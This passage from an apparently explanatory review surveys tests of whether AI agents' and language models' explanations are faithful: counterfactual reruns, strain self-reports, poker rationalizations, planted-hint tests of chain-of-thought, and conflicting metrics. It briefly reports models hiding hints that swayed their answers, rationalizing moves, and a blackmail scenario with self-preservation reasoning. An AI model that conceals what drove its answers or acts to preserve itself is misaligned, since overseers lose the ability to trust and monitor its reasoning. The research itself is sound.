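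Few explanations have such an answer key. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and Siegel (2026) rewarded models for mentioning inserted words or user opinions that had affected their answers. The score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a task that wasn't part of the training. The researchers also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. Such checks are necessary, but they can't show that the explanations would also score better on other measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that optimizing explanations for one measure of faithfulness doesn't consistently improve their scores on others.

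The choice of reader can even determine whether explanations help or hurt prediction. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations from their investigations, the models' new explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits. Strong readers did worse with them, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

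## How can these tests be applied to agents that act over many steps?

In the simplest tests, researchers change a question and the model answers it once. Agents are harder to test because each action changes the situations that follow, so a small change early in a run can lead to a completely different ending. The environment can also vary randomly at every step, as can a language model's choice of words, so two runs can end differently even if researchers change nothing.

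The reason for an action may also lie many steps away from it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same color. It may turn right because it picked up the blue key many steps earlier and the blue lock is on the right. They argue that explanations may need to mention past events, plans and trade-offs, such as speed against safety, as well as features of the current situation.

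An agent can explain an action before, during or after taking it, and the timing matters because an explanation written beforehand can influence the action, while one written afterward can be fitted to the outcome. Language-model agents may also store their reasoning in memory and rely on it later. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verify Before You Commit* that one unsupported assumption can spread through the rest of a run this way, although they tested their remedy only on question answering. They also use "faithful" differently, calling a step of reasoning unfaithful if the agent's evidence at that point doesn't support it. By that definition, an agent that acts on a wild guess reasons unfaithfully, even if it accurately reports that it guessed.

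### Three kinds of "what if"

With an agent, researchers can ask three different questions:

- **What if the situation had been different?** If the coin were on the left, the corridor agent would still go right. This tests claims about what causes its actions.
- **What if the agent had acted differently?** If someone forced its first move to the left, it would then make four moves right and stop two squares short of the coin. This tests claims about consequences.
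- **What if the agent had had another goal?** Nobody can ask the corridor agent this directly, because its network has no input for a goal. Retraining it with a different reward would produce a different agent.

Some agents have a goal that researchers can change. In an example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a self-driving taxi takes a long route because its current goal is to pick up a second passenger. It could explain that it would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the first passenger. If the taxi's software has a setting for the current goal, researchers can switch it to delivering the first passenger and check whether the taxi takes the shorter route.

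Researchers can rewrite a language-model agent's request, but the new request leads to new actions, which change how the environment responds. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) makes this point about agents that manage communication networks, where researchers have to simulate both the agent's choices and the network's response. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) takes a simpler approach. A simulator draws a nearly shortest path from the agent's starting point to a different goal, and a model predicts that goal after seeing half of the path. This tests whether the model can recognize goals from behavior, but it involves no explanations, and the simulator generates the new path instead of the agent.

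### Changed situations that the agent can reach

Most methods for generating counterfactuals look for the smallest change to a situation that would make the agent act differently. But in a game, two nearly identical screens can be many moves apart, or no sequence of moves may connect them. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the changed one.

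Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't take action a′ in situation x. Let A be a sequence of actions that leads from x to a new situation x′. RACCER scores it on three properties, and despite their names, lower is better for all of them:

reachability: R = number of actions in A,

fidelity: F = 1 − ∏ p(a), multiplied over the actions a in A,

stochastic certainty: S = 1 − P(the agent chooses a′ in x′).

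Here p(a) is the probability of action a. RACCER calculates it from the network's estimates of future reward using softmax, a formula that turns the estimates into probabilities that add up to 1. RACCER rescales R to between 0 and 1 and minimizes a weighted sum of the three scores, αR + βF + γS. It considers only situations in which the agent chooses a′.

"Fidelity" here means how likely the agent is to follow the path, not how well an explanation matches the agent's actions. Suppose an agent can open a door with a red or a blue key and nearly always picks blue. Saying that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key may be true, but it gives a misleading picture of the agent's habits. The score, F, is 1 minus the product of the action probabilities, so likelier paths score lower. If the path to the red key consists of three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1,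 F is 1 − 0.081, or about 0.92. A similar path to the blue key, with probabilities of 0.9 throughout, scores about 0.27.

The formula has two weaknesses. It penalizes long paths a second time, since even ten actions with a probability of 0.9 each give F = 0.65. It also assumes that the agent chooses actions at random with softmax probabilities, but agents of the kind tested normally take the action with the highest estimate.

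RACCER searches for a good path by building a tree of possible action sequences and replaying each candidate ten times to estimate S. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it in a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls regrow in its way. RACCER's average S was 0.18, so the agent took the desired action about 82% of the time. A rival method that directly generates altered situations scored 0.99. But it got the worst possible score of 1 whenever its situation didn't appear in a search tree of limited depth, so its score mostly reflects how hard its situations were to reach. RACCER found no answer in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never take the action in question.

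In the user study, 58 people saw the competing method's counterfactuals and 63 saw RACCER's. They studied ten situations for each of two agents, then predicted the agents' actions in ten new situations without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185). There was no control group that studied the situations without explanations, so the study didn't measure how much either kind helped.

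The two agents also had different priorities, with one keeping costs low and the other finishing as quickly as possible. When asked which agent to use for each purpose, people in the RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. Guessing would give 50%, so people could predict three quarters of the agents' actions but could barely tell which agent had which priority.

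### Forcing a different action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, change the agent's action instead of its situation. Their program, COViz, works on a simulated highway:

1. At each moment, force the car to take its second-best action.
2. Let the agent drive as usual for the rest of a seven-step clip.
3. Reload the simulation and let the agent take the action it preferred.
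4. Show both outcomes in one video, with a red outline marking where the other car would have gone.

COViz chooses which moments to show by computing |V(end of the chosen path) − V(end of the forced path)|, where V is the agent's estimate of future reward. A large difference means that, by the agent's estimate, the forced action would have led to a much better or worse state than the action it chose.

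The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants then judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized. Some saw reward bars like those in the strategy game.

| What people saw | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 31% | Not tested |
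| COViz clips | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz clips and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of clips and bars did significantly better than everything else in both studies. In the second study, everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but in the first study each person saw only one kind of explanation. Amitai and colleagues describe the clips and the bars as better than random on their own, but if each question had only two possible answers, only the combination beat the 50% expected from guessing. When people in the second study ranked the explanations by preference, 53% put the combination last and 57% put the COViz clips first.

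A single forced action often makes little difference, because the agent can undo it. When Amitai and colleagues chose when to force an action by the gap between the agent's estimates for different actions, the agent's car usually returned to its original path, so the videos with and without the forced action were almost identical. They suggest forcing several actions in a row. Even a clear difference between the videos shows only what an action led to, not why the agent chose it.

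### Reports of strain during an impossible task

Language-model agents can describe themselves while they act, which allows another kind of test. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether these self-descriptions stay the same when only the wording around the agent changes.

Four leading models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. The models didn't know that the task was impossible. With every tool call, they had to describe their current state in a few words and rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They also had a tool that supposedly cleared internal caches and restored a neutral state, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. In a control condition, the models had a tool for checking the system's status instead of the reset tool.

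None of the 200 runs succeeded, including those in follow-up experiments. Yet after a model used the "restorative" tool, its reported strain fell by an average of 1.17 points by the next tool call:

| Model | Change after the "restorative" tool | Change after the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

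The models decided when to use the tools, so they may have used them when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The status check had a smaller effect for every model, which helps rule this out. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because its ratings were already low.

Szeider then varied the tool's description and its reply separately. The restorative description with a plainer reply lowered strain by 1.29 points, about as much as the full version. The restorative reply with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1 but affected the other three models. The plainer description wasn't fully neutral, because it still included a promise of "a fresh start."

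In another version, the models had instructions to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat language about strain as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly. Claude never used the tool under these instructions, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell whether its ratings fell.

The main result has two possible explanations, which Szeider's data can't distinguish. The models may have written whatever suited the story, without any internal change. Or the description may have changed something inside them, as a sugar pill can reduce pain, and they reported that change accurately. Under either explanation, the ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task. This is clearest in the version with explicit instructions, where the models were supposed to rate progress and there was none.

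The test covers a model's reports of an internal state, not its reasons for acting, so a model could fail it and still explain correctly why it resubmitted a form. Researchers could use the same method to test reasons by rewording something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the agent's stated reason changes while its action stays the same.

### What agents say, believe and do

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations, beliefs and actions in poker games between six language models and several simple programs. Before each action, a model wrote a short explanation and committed to its move. It also kept scores from 0 to 1 for each opponent on traits such as aggressiveness. Another language model then checked the explanation against the move and facts such as the estimated chance of winning.

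The checker judged 31% of explanations to be rationalizations before any shared cards were on the table, and 61% to 65% afterward. The figure was 77% for high-risk moves and 38% for others. The category includes implausible explanations and ones that left out a relevant belief, and the check was for consistency, not for what had caused the move, so the models didn't necessarily hide their real reasons that often. The checker was also less reliable once there were shared cards, so some of the increase may be due to its mistakes.

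The experiment with the opponent profiles is stronger evidence about causes. Wang and colleagues raised or lowered one score, for example from 0.5 to 0.92, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They repeated each condition 50 times per model to separate the effect from chance. Altering aggressiveness changed about 26% of moves, and altering risk tolerance changed 27%. Nearly nine in ten of the shifts were in the expected direction. The stored beliefs therefore influenced the models' play. A useful next step would be to check whether the models mentioned an opponent's profile in the decisions where changing it changed the move.

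### Explaining features or whole trajectories

*From Features to Actions* compares explanations based on features with those based on whole runs. For a program that sorted job advertisements, standard methods gave stable rankings of influential words. For agents, GPT-5 read complete logs and marked six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state.

On 50 airline customer-service tasks, GPT-5 flagged state-tracking problems in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers also trained a simple model to predict success from the six labels, then ranked the labels by how much they affected its predictions. You can use the log to find where a particular run went wrong, but not the ranking, because it summarizes many runs.

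This is a good argument for looking at whole runs, but it doesn't establish that the resulting explanations are true. The sample is small, and its totals are inconsistent. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes. Harder tasks could also cause both the tracking problems and the failures. Reading a log is an unreliable way to find causes. According to Shah, the best methods that rely on a model's judgment identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

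Pakhomov (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argues that anyone who blames an agent's behavior on its history should test that claim with an experiment. Researchers would freeze a run partway through, change only the history the agent sees, and let the run continue.

### A test for whole trajectories

The following procedure combines parts of these studies but is not an established test. In the invented example, an airline agent is about to refuse a refund.

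1. Save the run partway through, including the agent's memory and the state of the booking system.
2. On a copy of the run, ask the agent for its reason. It answers that the ticket is non-refundable. Using a copy keeps the question from affecting the agent's later behavior.
3. Restore the saved state and let the run continue unchanged 50 times, recording how often the customer gets a refund. This also shows how much the outcome varies by chance, which limits how well anyone could predict it.
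4. Restore the state again, change one thing and run it another 50 times. The change could be to the situation (a refundable ticket), an earlier action or the agent's instructions. Some changes should be ones that the explanation implies won't matter, such as the customer's name.
5. Show readers the run so far and the change, and ask how often the agent will now give a refund. Only half of them see the explanation.
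6. Compare their predictions with the results.

Because the outcome is a percentage, the score can use squared errors:

score = 1 − (average squared error with the explanation) / (average squared error without it).

Suppose the agent gives a refund in 82% of the changed runs. Readers without the explanation predict 50%, for a squared error of 0.32² = 0.1024. Readers with it predict 90%, for a squared error of 0.08² = 0.0064. The explanation therefore removes about 94% of the error, which gives a score of 0.94 on the same scale as NSG. A real test would average the errors over many saved states and changes.

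A restored run may not continue as the original did. Pakhomov restored identical snapshots with identical random settings, and the restored runs agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states in one measurement and 20 in another. Researchers should therefore compare changed runs with restored, unchanged runs, not with the original.

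These tests also need many reruns. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a handful isn't enough to support claims about causes. Its repeated sampling showed that models' sentences about self-preservation in a blackmail scenario had almost no effect on their final decisions. With 50 runs per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages can be as large as 20 percentage points, and cutting it to 10 takes about 200 runs.

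The runs in *From Features to Actions* cost $11.36 for 50 airline tasks and $14.15 for 33 web-browsing tasks, or about 23 and 43 cents per task. At those rates, a test with 100 saved states, one change per state and 50 runs per condition would need 10,000 runs and cost roughly $2,300 to $4,300. With 200 runs per condition, it would cost four times as much. Starting partway through a run should save some money, but newer models or longer tasks could cost far more.

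Human readers also have to be paid. If 40 people judge each change and each person judges 20 changes, a test with 100 changes needs 200 people. At the $3 base payment in the highway study, that would total $600, but the payment would probably need to be higher because reading an agent's log takes much longer than watching a short driving clip.

Researchers have already tried most of the parts separately:

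| Part of the test | Tried by | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved run | Pakhomov | Restored runs often differed from the original |
| Changing a step and rerunning the agent | Shah; *CausalFlow* | No readers predicted the results |
| Repeating each condition 50 times | Wang and colleagues | They changed only beliefs about opponents |
| Predicting with and without an explanation | Hong and Roth; Mayne and colleagues | Single answers, not runs |

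Shah also checked the rerunning method on artificial systems with known causes. In one, two steps together determined the outcome and a third had no effect. The method assigned the steps 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, for a total of 0.909. The correct total was 0.91.

The whole test requires an environment that researchers can save and restore, such as a game or a simulated airline desk. An agent that sends real emails or trades on a live market can't undo its actions, so researchers would have to simulate how other people respond. Any mistake in the simulation could make a true explanation look false.

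## Why do the measures disagree?

Two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, sometimes because one is flawed, but often because they measure different properties. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two scores from research on language models, are an example.

### Enough to cause the action, or needed for it?

Both scores apply to explanations that pick out part of the input. Let s(x) be how strongly the model supports its choice when it sees the whole input x, for example the probability it gives to the action. If an explanation picks out the features R, then

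sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R).

Sufficiency measures how much support is lost when the model is given only R, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when R is removed, so higher is better.

In an invented example, a driving agent brakes when it sees the brake lights of the car ahead, a pedestrian and a crossing. Researchers hide some of these and record its score for braking:

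| What the agent sees | Score for braking |
|---|---|
| Brake lights, pedestrian and crossing | 1.0 |
| Brake lights only | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.2 |
| Brake lights and crossing | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian and crossing | 0.9 |

One person explains the braking by the brake lights, and another by the pedestrian:

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
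| Brake lights | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

"Brake lights" scores best on sufficiency and "pedestrian" scores best on comprehensiveness, even though every number is exact. Brake lights alone give the agent a fair reason to brake, but it hardly needs them when a pedestrian is at a crossing. A pedestrian alone means little because they could be on the sidewalk, but the agent loses 40% of its support if it misses a pedestrian at the crossing. Sufficiency suits an engineer who wants to know whether the agent reacts to brake lights on an empty road, while comprehensiveness suits one who worries about a camera that misses pedestrians.

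More generally, if either of two features is enough by itself to produce the behavior, removing one changes nothing, so each scores zero on comprehensiveness. If the agent needs both, neither has much effect alone, so each scores badly on sufficiency.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a reversal that also involves infidelity, a score for explanations that give every feature a number. Infidelity is the average squared error when those numbers serve as predictions of how far the model's score will move. In their example, a model has a score of 20 on an input with four features, and the changes to predict are the drops from removing one feature at a time:

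| Two highest-rated features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it scores worst on the other two measures.

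### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form:

score = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))], where x′ comes from ν.

Here ν determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original, ℓ is the rule for judging each comparison, and A combines the judgments into one number. Five of the eight show how much these choices vary:

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts as a good result | How results are combined |
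|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the marked features | The score falls | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The marked features alone | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| PGI | Noise on the highest-rated features | The score moves far, up or down | Average |
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | The score moves as far as predicted | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Larger drops go with higher total ratings | Correlation |

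A small difference in scoring rules can reverse the verdict on an explanation. Suppose glare on the windshield makes the driving agent less sure that it should brake, and an explanation marks the glare as important. Removing the glare raises the score for braking. This counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness, where only a fall counts in its favor, but it counts in favor under a rule like PGI's, where a change in either direction does. The method of combining results matters too. If every rating in an otherwise perfect explanation is ten times too large, the explanation still has a perfect correlation but a very poor infidelity score.

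This common form covers tests that change the input of a fixed prediction model. It doesn't cover retraining, and Shanklin and colleagues did not apply it to agents that act over many steps. Measuring explanations of such agents involves more choices, such as whether to compare actions or total reward. This choice alone can make measures disagree, because a copy of an agent can match 98% of its actions and still earn no reward.

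### Does the word "faithful" settle the choices?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate. The explanation "brake lights" is ambiguous because it could mean that the agent wouldn't have braked without them, or that they were enough to make it brake. A list of ratings is also ambiguous, since readers can take it as a prediction of what each change would do, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the top few features. Evaluators therefore have to choose which claim to test based on the explanation's purpose.

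Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for the disagreement among their eight measures. One is that researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, with some requiring a match to the model's internal computation. They reject this because all eight measures score explanations by the model's responses. The other is that the measures might all estimate the same quantity with different errors, as thermometers do. They reject this too, because each measure defines a different quantity.

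The paper's argument against treating the measures as thermometers is convincing, since the numbers in the braking example contain no error. Its argument against attributing the disagreement to rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. The common form only admits measures based on the model's responses to inputs, so it excludes the view that faithfulness requires looking inside the model. The paper does limit its conclusion to measures of this kind.

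They also tested how far a real purpose can narrow the choices. In the United States, lenders who deny someone credit must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking those reasons with Shapley values. These would divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score among factors such as missed payments.

The choice of approved applicant for the comparison depends partly on the notice's purpose. The notice is supposed to tell people where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favor a comparison with someone who barely qualified. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a very strong applicant instead.

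The purpose of an explanation doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the entry for credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that entry were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

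Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone wouldn't always work either. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so each would appear to have no effect.

Subhash and colleagues give another example of how needs differ. A loan applicant needs every listed factor to make a difference when changed, while a scientist looking for discoveries may accept some false leads to avoid missing a real one.

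### Are some measures simply bad instruments?

Some measures are wrong because they fail tests that any sensible measure should pass, so not every disagreement comes from an open choice.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods for checking psychological tests. They compared four ways of making saliency maps for a network that sorts small photos into ten classes. They also included an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photo without using the network. For one measure, they deleted pixels from most to least important and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. For another, they deleted the least important pixels first, so a smaller fall was better.

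The researchers then tested whether each measure ranked the methods in the same order from photo to photo. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if it is random. A common minimum for reliability is 0.65, but the highest value was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest was 0.37.

Some of this inconsistency could be real, because one method might explain photos of frogs better and another might explain ships better. Other results are harder to excuse:

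- When the deleted pixels took on the average color, a method called gradient × input came first on the test that starts with the most important pixels. When they took on random colors, SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first. None of the maps says anything about replacement colors.
- On the test that starts with the least important pixels, the edge detector got the best score. It did well because it gives low ratings to large areas of plain color, and replacing those with the average color removes little information.

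If a picture made without the network scores better on a test than explanations of that network, the test can't be justified for any purpose. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, though, and they present their results as a warning about what can happen, not as a general verdict on these measures. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) checked four measures against a transparent model for which the right explanation was known. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it concluded that such measures aren't reliable enough for real use.

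### Can a measure recognize a better explanation?

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a score for the measures themselves. If u is a more faithful explanation than v, the diagnosticity of a measure F is

D(F) = P(F rates u above v, given that u is more faithful than v).

Because nobody knows for certain which explanations are faithful, they paired explanations from standard methods with random ratings and assumed that the random ones were worse. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. These are the average results for two text classifiers, BERT and a simpler network:

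| Measure | BERT | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last measure scores below the 50% a coin flip would get because it often fails to separate the two explanations, not because it favors the wrong one. Removing one word rarely changes the decision, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

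Zaman and Srivastava found the same problem when they edited facts stored in language models to create true and false explanations. One of their tests replaces a model's reasoning with three dots. When the test checked only whether the answer changed, it scored the true explanation higher in just 0.8% of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about simple facts. When they measured how far the answer's probability moved, the figure rose to 82.4%, but it was only 28.0% for Gemma 2 9B. Measuring the change in probability therefore fixes part of the problem, but a test that works on one model may not work on another.

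Diagnosticity, as Chan and colleagues measured it, is also an undemanding test, because telling an explanation from random numbers is much easier than telling it from one that is plausible but slightly wrong. The comparison may favor comprehensiveness, because one of the standard methods, word omission, rates each word by how far the model's confidence falls without it, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing.

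Good measures can still disagree. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest average diagnosticity for both classifiers, yet they conflict in the braking example. Researchers should therefore discard measures that fail basic checks, but they shouldn't expect the remaining ones to agree.

### Tests that plant a hint

For language models that write out their reasoning, researchers can plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. All the results below concern single answers, not agents that take many steps. A typical test has four steps:

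1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint toward a different answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint, usually by asking another language model.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) introduced this kind of test and found that models justified the biased answers without mentioning the bias. Anthropic followed with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six types of hint, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). These models were trained to reason at length before answering, but they also mentioned the hints at low rates.

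In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test with three small models. For every model, dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of the answers that followed the hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. With two larger models, the lowest rate was 65%.

They then applied other measures to the same "unfaithful" reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so in those cases the model was using what it had written. Another test trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the texts that could be scored contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

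*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, and the difference between them explains much of this conflict. Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to reflect how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. The written reasoning can influence the answer and still omit a hint that shaped the reasoning.

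Zaman and Srivastava tested this possibility directly. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, and c the reasoning the model wrote without the hint. Adding the hint gives the question x_h and the reasoning c_h. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect is the change in a model's answers when it sees the hint-influenced reasoning but not the hint. When the hint was an expert's opinion, all three small models became more likely to give the hinted answer. So the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

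They argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text must leave something out. As evidence, they sampled the reasoning many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint, an expert's opinion, was close to 90%. But a 13% chance per sample would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%), and a user who read only one explanation would then miss the hint 87% of the time. When the hint was a hidden label or a black square that marked the answer, taking more samples hardly raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

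These explanations can fairly be called incomplete, but the test keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. In these cases, the explanation often omits the one fact a reader would need to predict the model's answer without the hint.

### How a model can fail the hint test and do well on NSG

Explanations that look unfaithful in hint tests can still improve predictions of a model's behavior, as the normalized simulatability gains (NSG) of 11% to 37% show. Suppose hints change 100 of a model's answers and its explanations mention the hint in only 10 cases. The hint test would count the other 90 explanations as unfaithful. But when researchers change ordinary details of the questions instead, such as a patient's age, the model's explanations might remove a third of readers' errors in predicting its answers. Both results can be true because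 a model can accurately describe how it weighs age and blood pressure and still leave out a planted hint.

The choice of situations creates most of this conflict. Suppose an NSG test changes the situation by removing the hint from the question. If the reasoning never mentions the hint, a reader will expect the same answer and will often be wrong, so NSG would be low too. For example, before Hase and Potts trained their models, the reasoning on one dataset rarely revealed that a planted cue had changed the answer.

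Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because the tests count only answers that a hint changes, and hints should sway stronger models less often. They also quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues also checked which changes most often led to misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations that misled all five readers were about 1.4 times as common if the person's education had changed, and 1.25 times as common if their occupation had. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and weren't hiding social bias.

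That conclusion holds for the ordinary cases they tested. An average over ordinary cases can look good even if a model consistently omits one rare but important influence. NSG is therefore the better guide to everyday predictability, while hint tests are better for finding out whether a model reports a specific influence. (An observer's ability to detect such things is called monitorability.)

### Where the answers are wrong

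Researchers can also check measures against people's judgments. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses 1,303 reasoning texts that people labeled faithful or unfaithful. Four models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the texts while answering single questions.

For each method of detection, the researchers calculated the AUROC, the chance that it finds a random unfaithful text more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. These results are for the 633 texts on which they could compare all the methods:

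| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Flagging every wrong answer worked at least as well as any automatic measure, because 69% of the unfaithful texts in the full set led to wrong answers. A detector can seem to find unfaithful reasoning when it is only finding mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers looked at correct and wrong answers separately. Three measures did moderately well on correct answers, with scores of 0.63 to 0.67, although two of them worked only when read in reverse. On wrong answers, none did detectably better than guessing, though the ranges of uncertainty were wide enough to allow a modest effect. The language model judge still did better than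 chance.

The step-removal score is one of the measures that gave the reverse of the expected result. It is the average change in the answer's probability when one step of the reasoning is deleted at a time, and a large change is supposed to mean the reasoning is faithful. But among correct answers, faithful texts averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has only built a justification for a given answer may depend on every line of it. Similarly, the brake lights score badly on comprehensiveness because the agent has another good reason to brake. Both tests measure whether the model needs a particular step or input, which doesn't establish whether the explanation is true.

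The labels are a weak point because the people who wrote them couldn't see inside the models and, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, may have known which answers were wrong. The researchers therefore built a separate set of cases with planted hints, where the label depended on whether the model had switched its answer. The step-removal score was reversed there too, at 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for another. This supports their account of what the score measures, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because the "genuine" texts came from problems the models had already solved without a hint, where a missing step should matter less.

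### The measures side by side

A good score supports only a limited conclusion, which depends on what researchers compared and in which situations:

| Measure | What is compared | Situations | Reader | How results are combined | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | The surrogate's and the agent's actions | Recorded runs of the agent or the surrogate | None | Share of matches | The surrogate predicts most actions in situations like these |
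| Reward gap | Total rewards | Separate runs of each | None | Difference between averages | The surrogate does the task about as well |
| Sufficiency | Support with the whole input and with the marked features alone | Inputs with the rest removed | None | Average drop (low is good) | The marked features are nearly enough for the choice |
| Comprehensiveness | Support with and without the marked features | Inputs with those features removed | None | Average drop (high is good) | The choice depends on the marked features |
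| Critical-step fidelity | Final reward with and without random actions at the marked steps | Altered runs | None | Change in reward, adjusted for the number of steps | Success depended on what the agent did at those steps |
| Simulatability gain | Predictions with and without the explanation | New situations, usually ordinary ones | People or models | Difference in accuracy | The explanation helped these readers predict behavior |
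| NSG | Predictions with and without the explanation | Changed versions of a question | Mostly models so far | Share of the possible improvement | The explanation helped these readers predict the effects of such changes |
| Planted-hint test | The hint and the written reasoning | Questions where the hint changed the answer | Usually a model | Share of texts that mention the hint | The model reports influences of this kind |
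| Step removal | The answer's probability with and without each step | The same question with shortened reasoning | None | Average change | The answer depends on the written steps |

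## Can people recognize a wrong goal or a flawed agent from an explanation?

None of these scores directly measures whether a reader would notice that something is wrong with an agent. To test this, researchers build an agent with a known goal or defect, explain its behavior to human readers, and ask them what it is trying to do or what is wrong with it. All the agents in these studies act over many steps.

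### Naming the agent's goal

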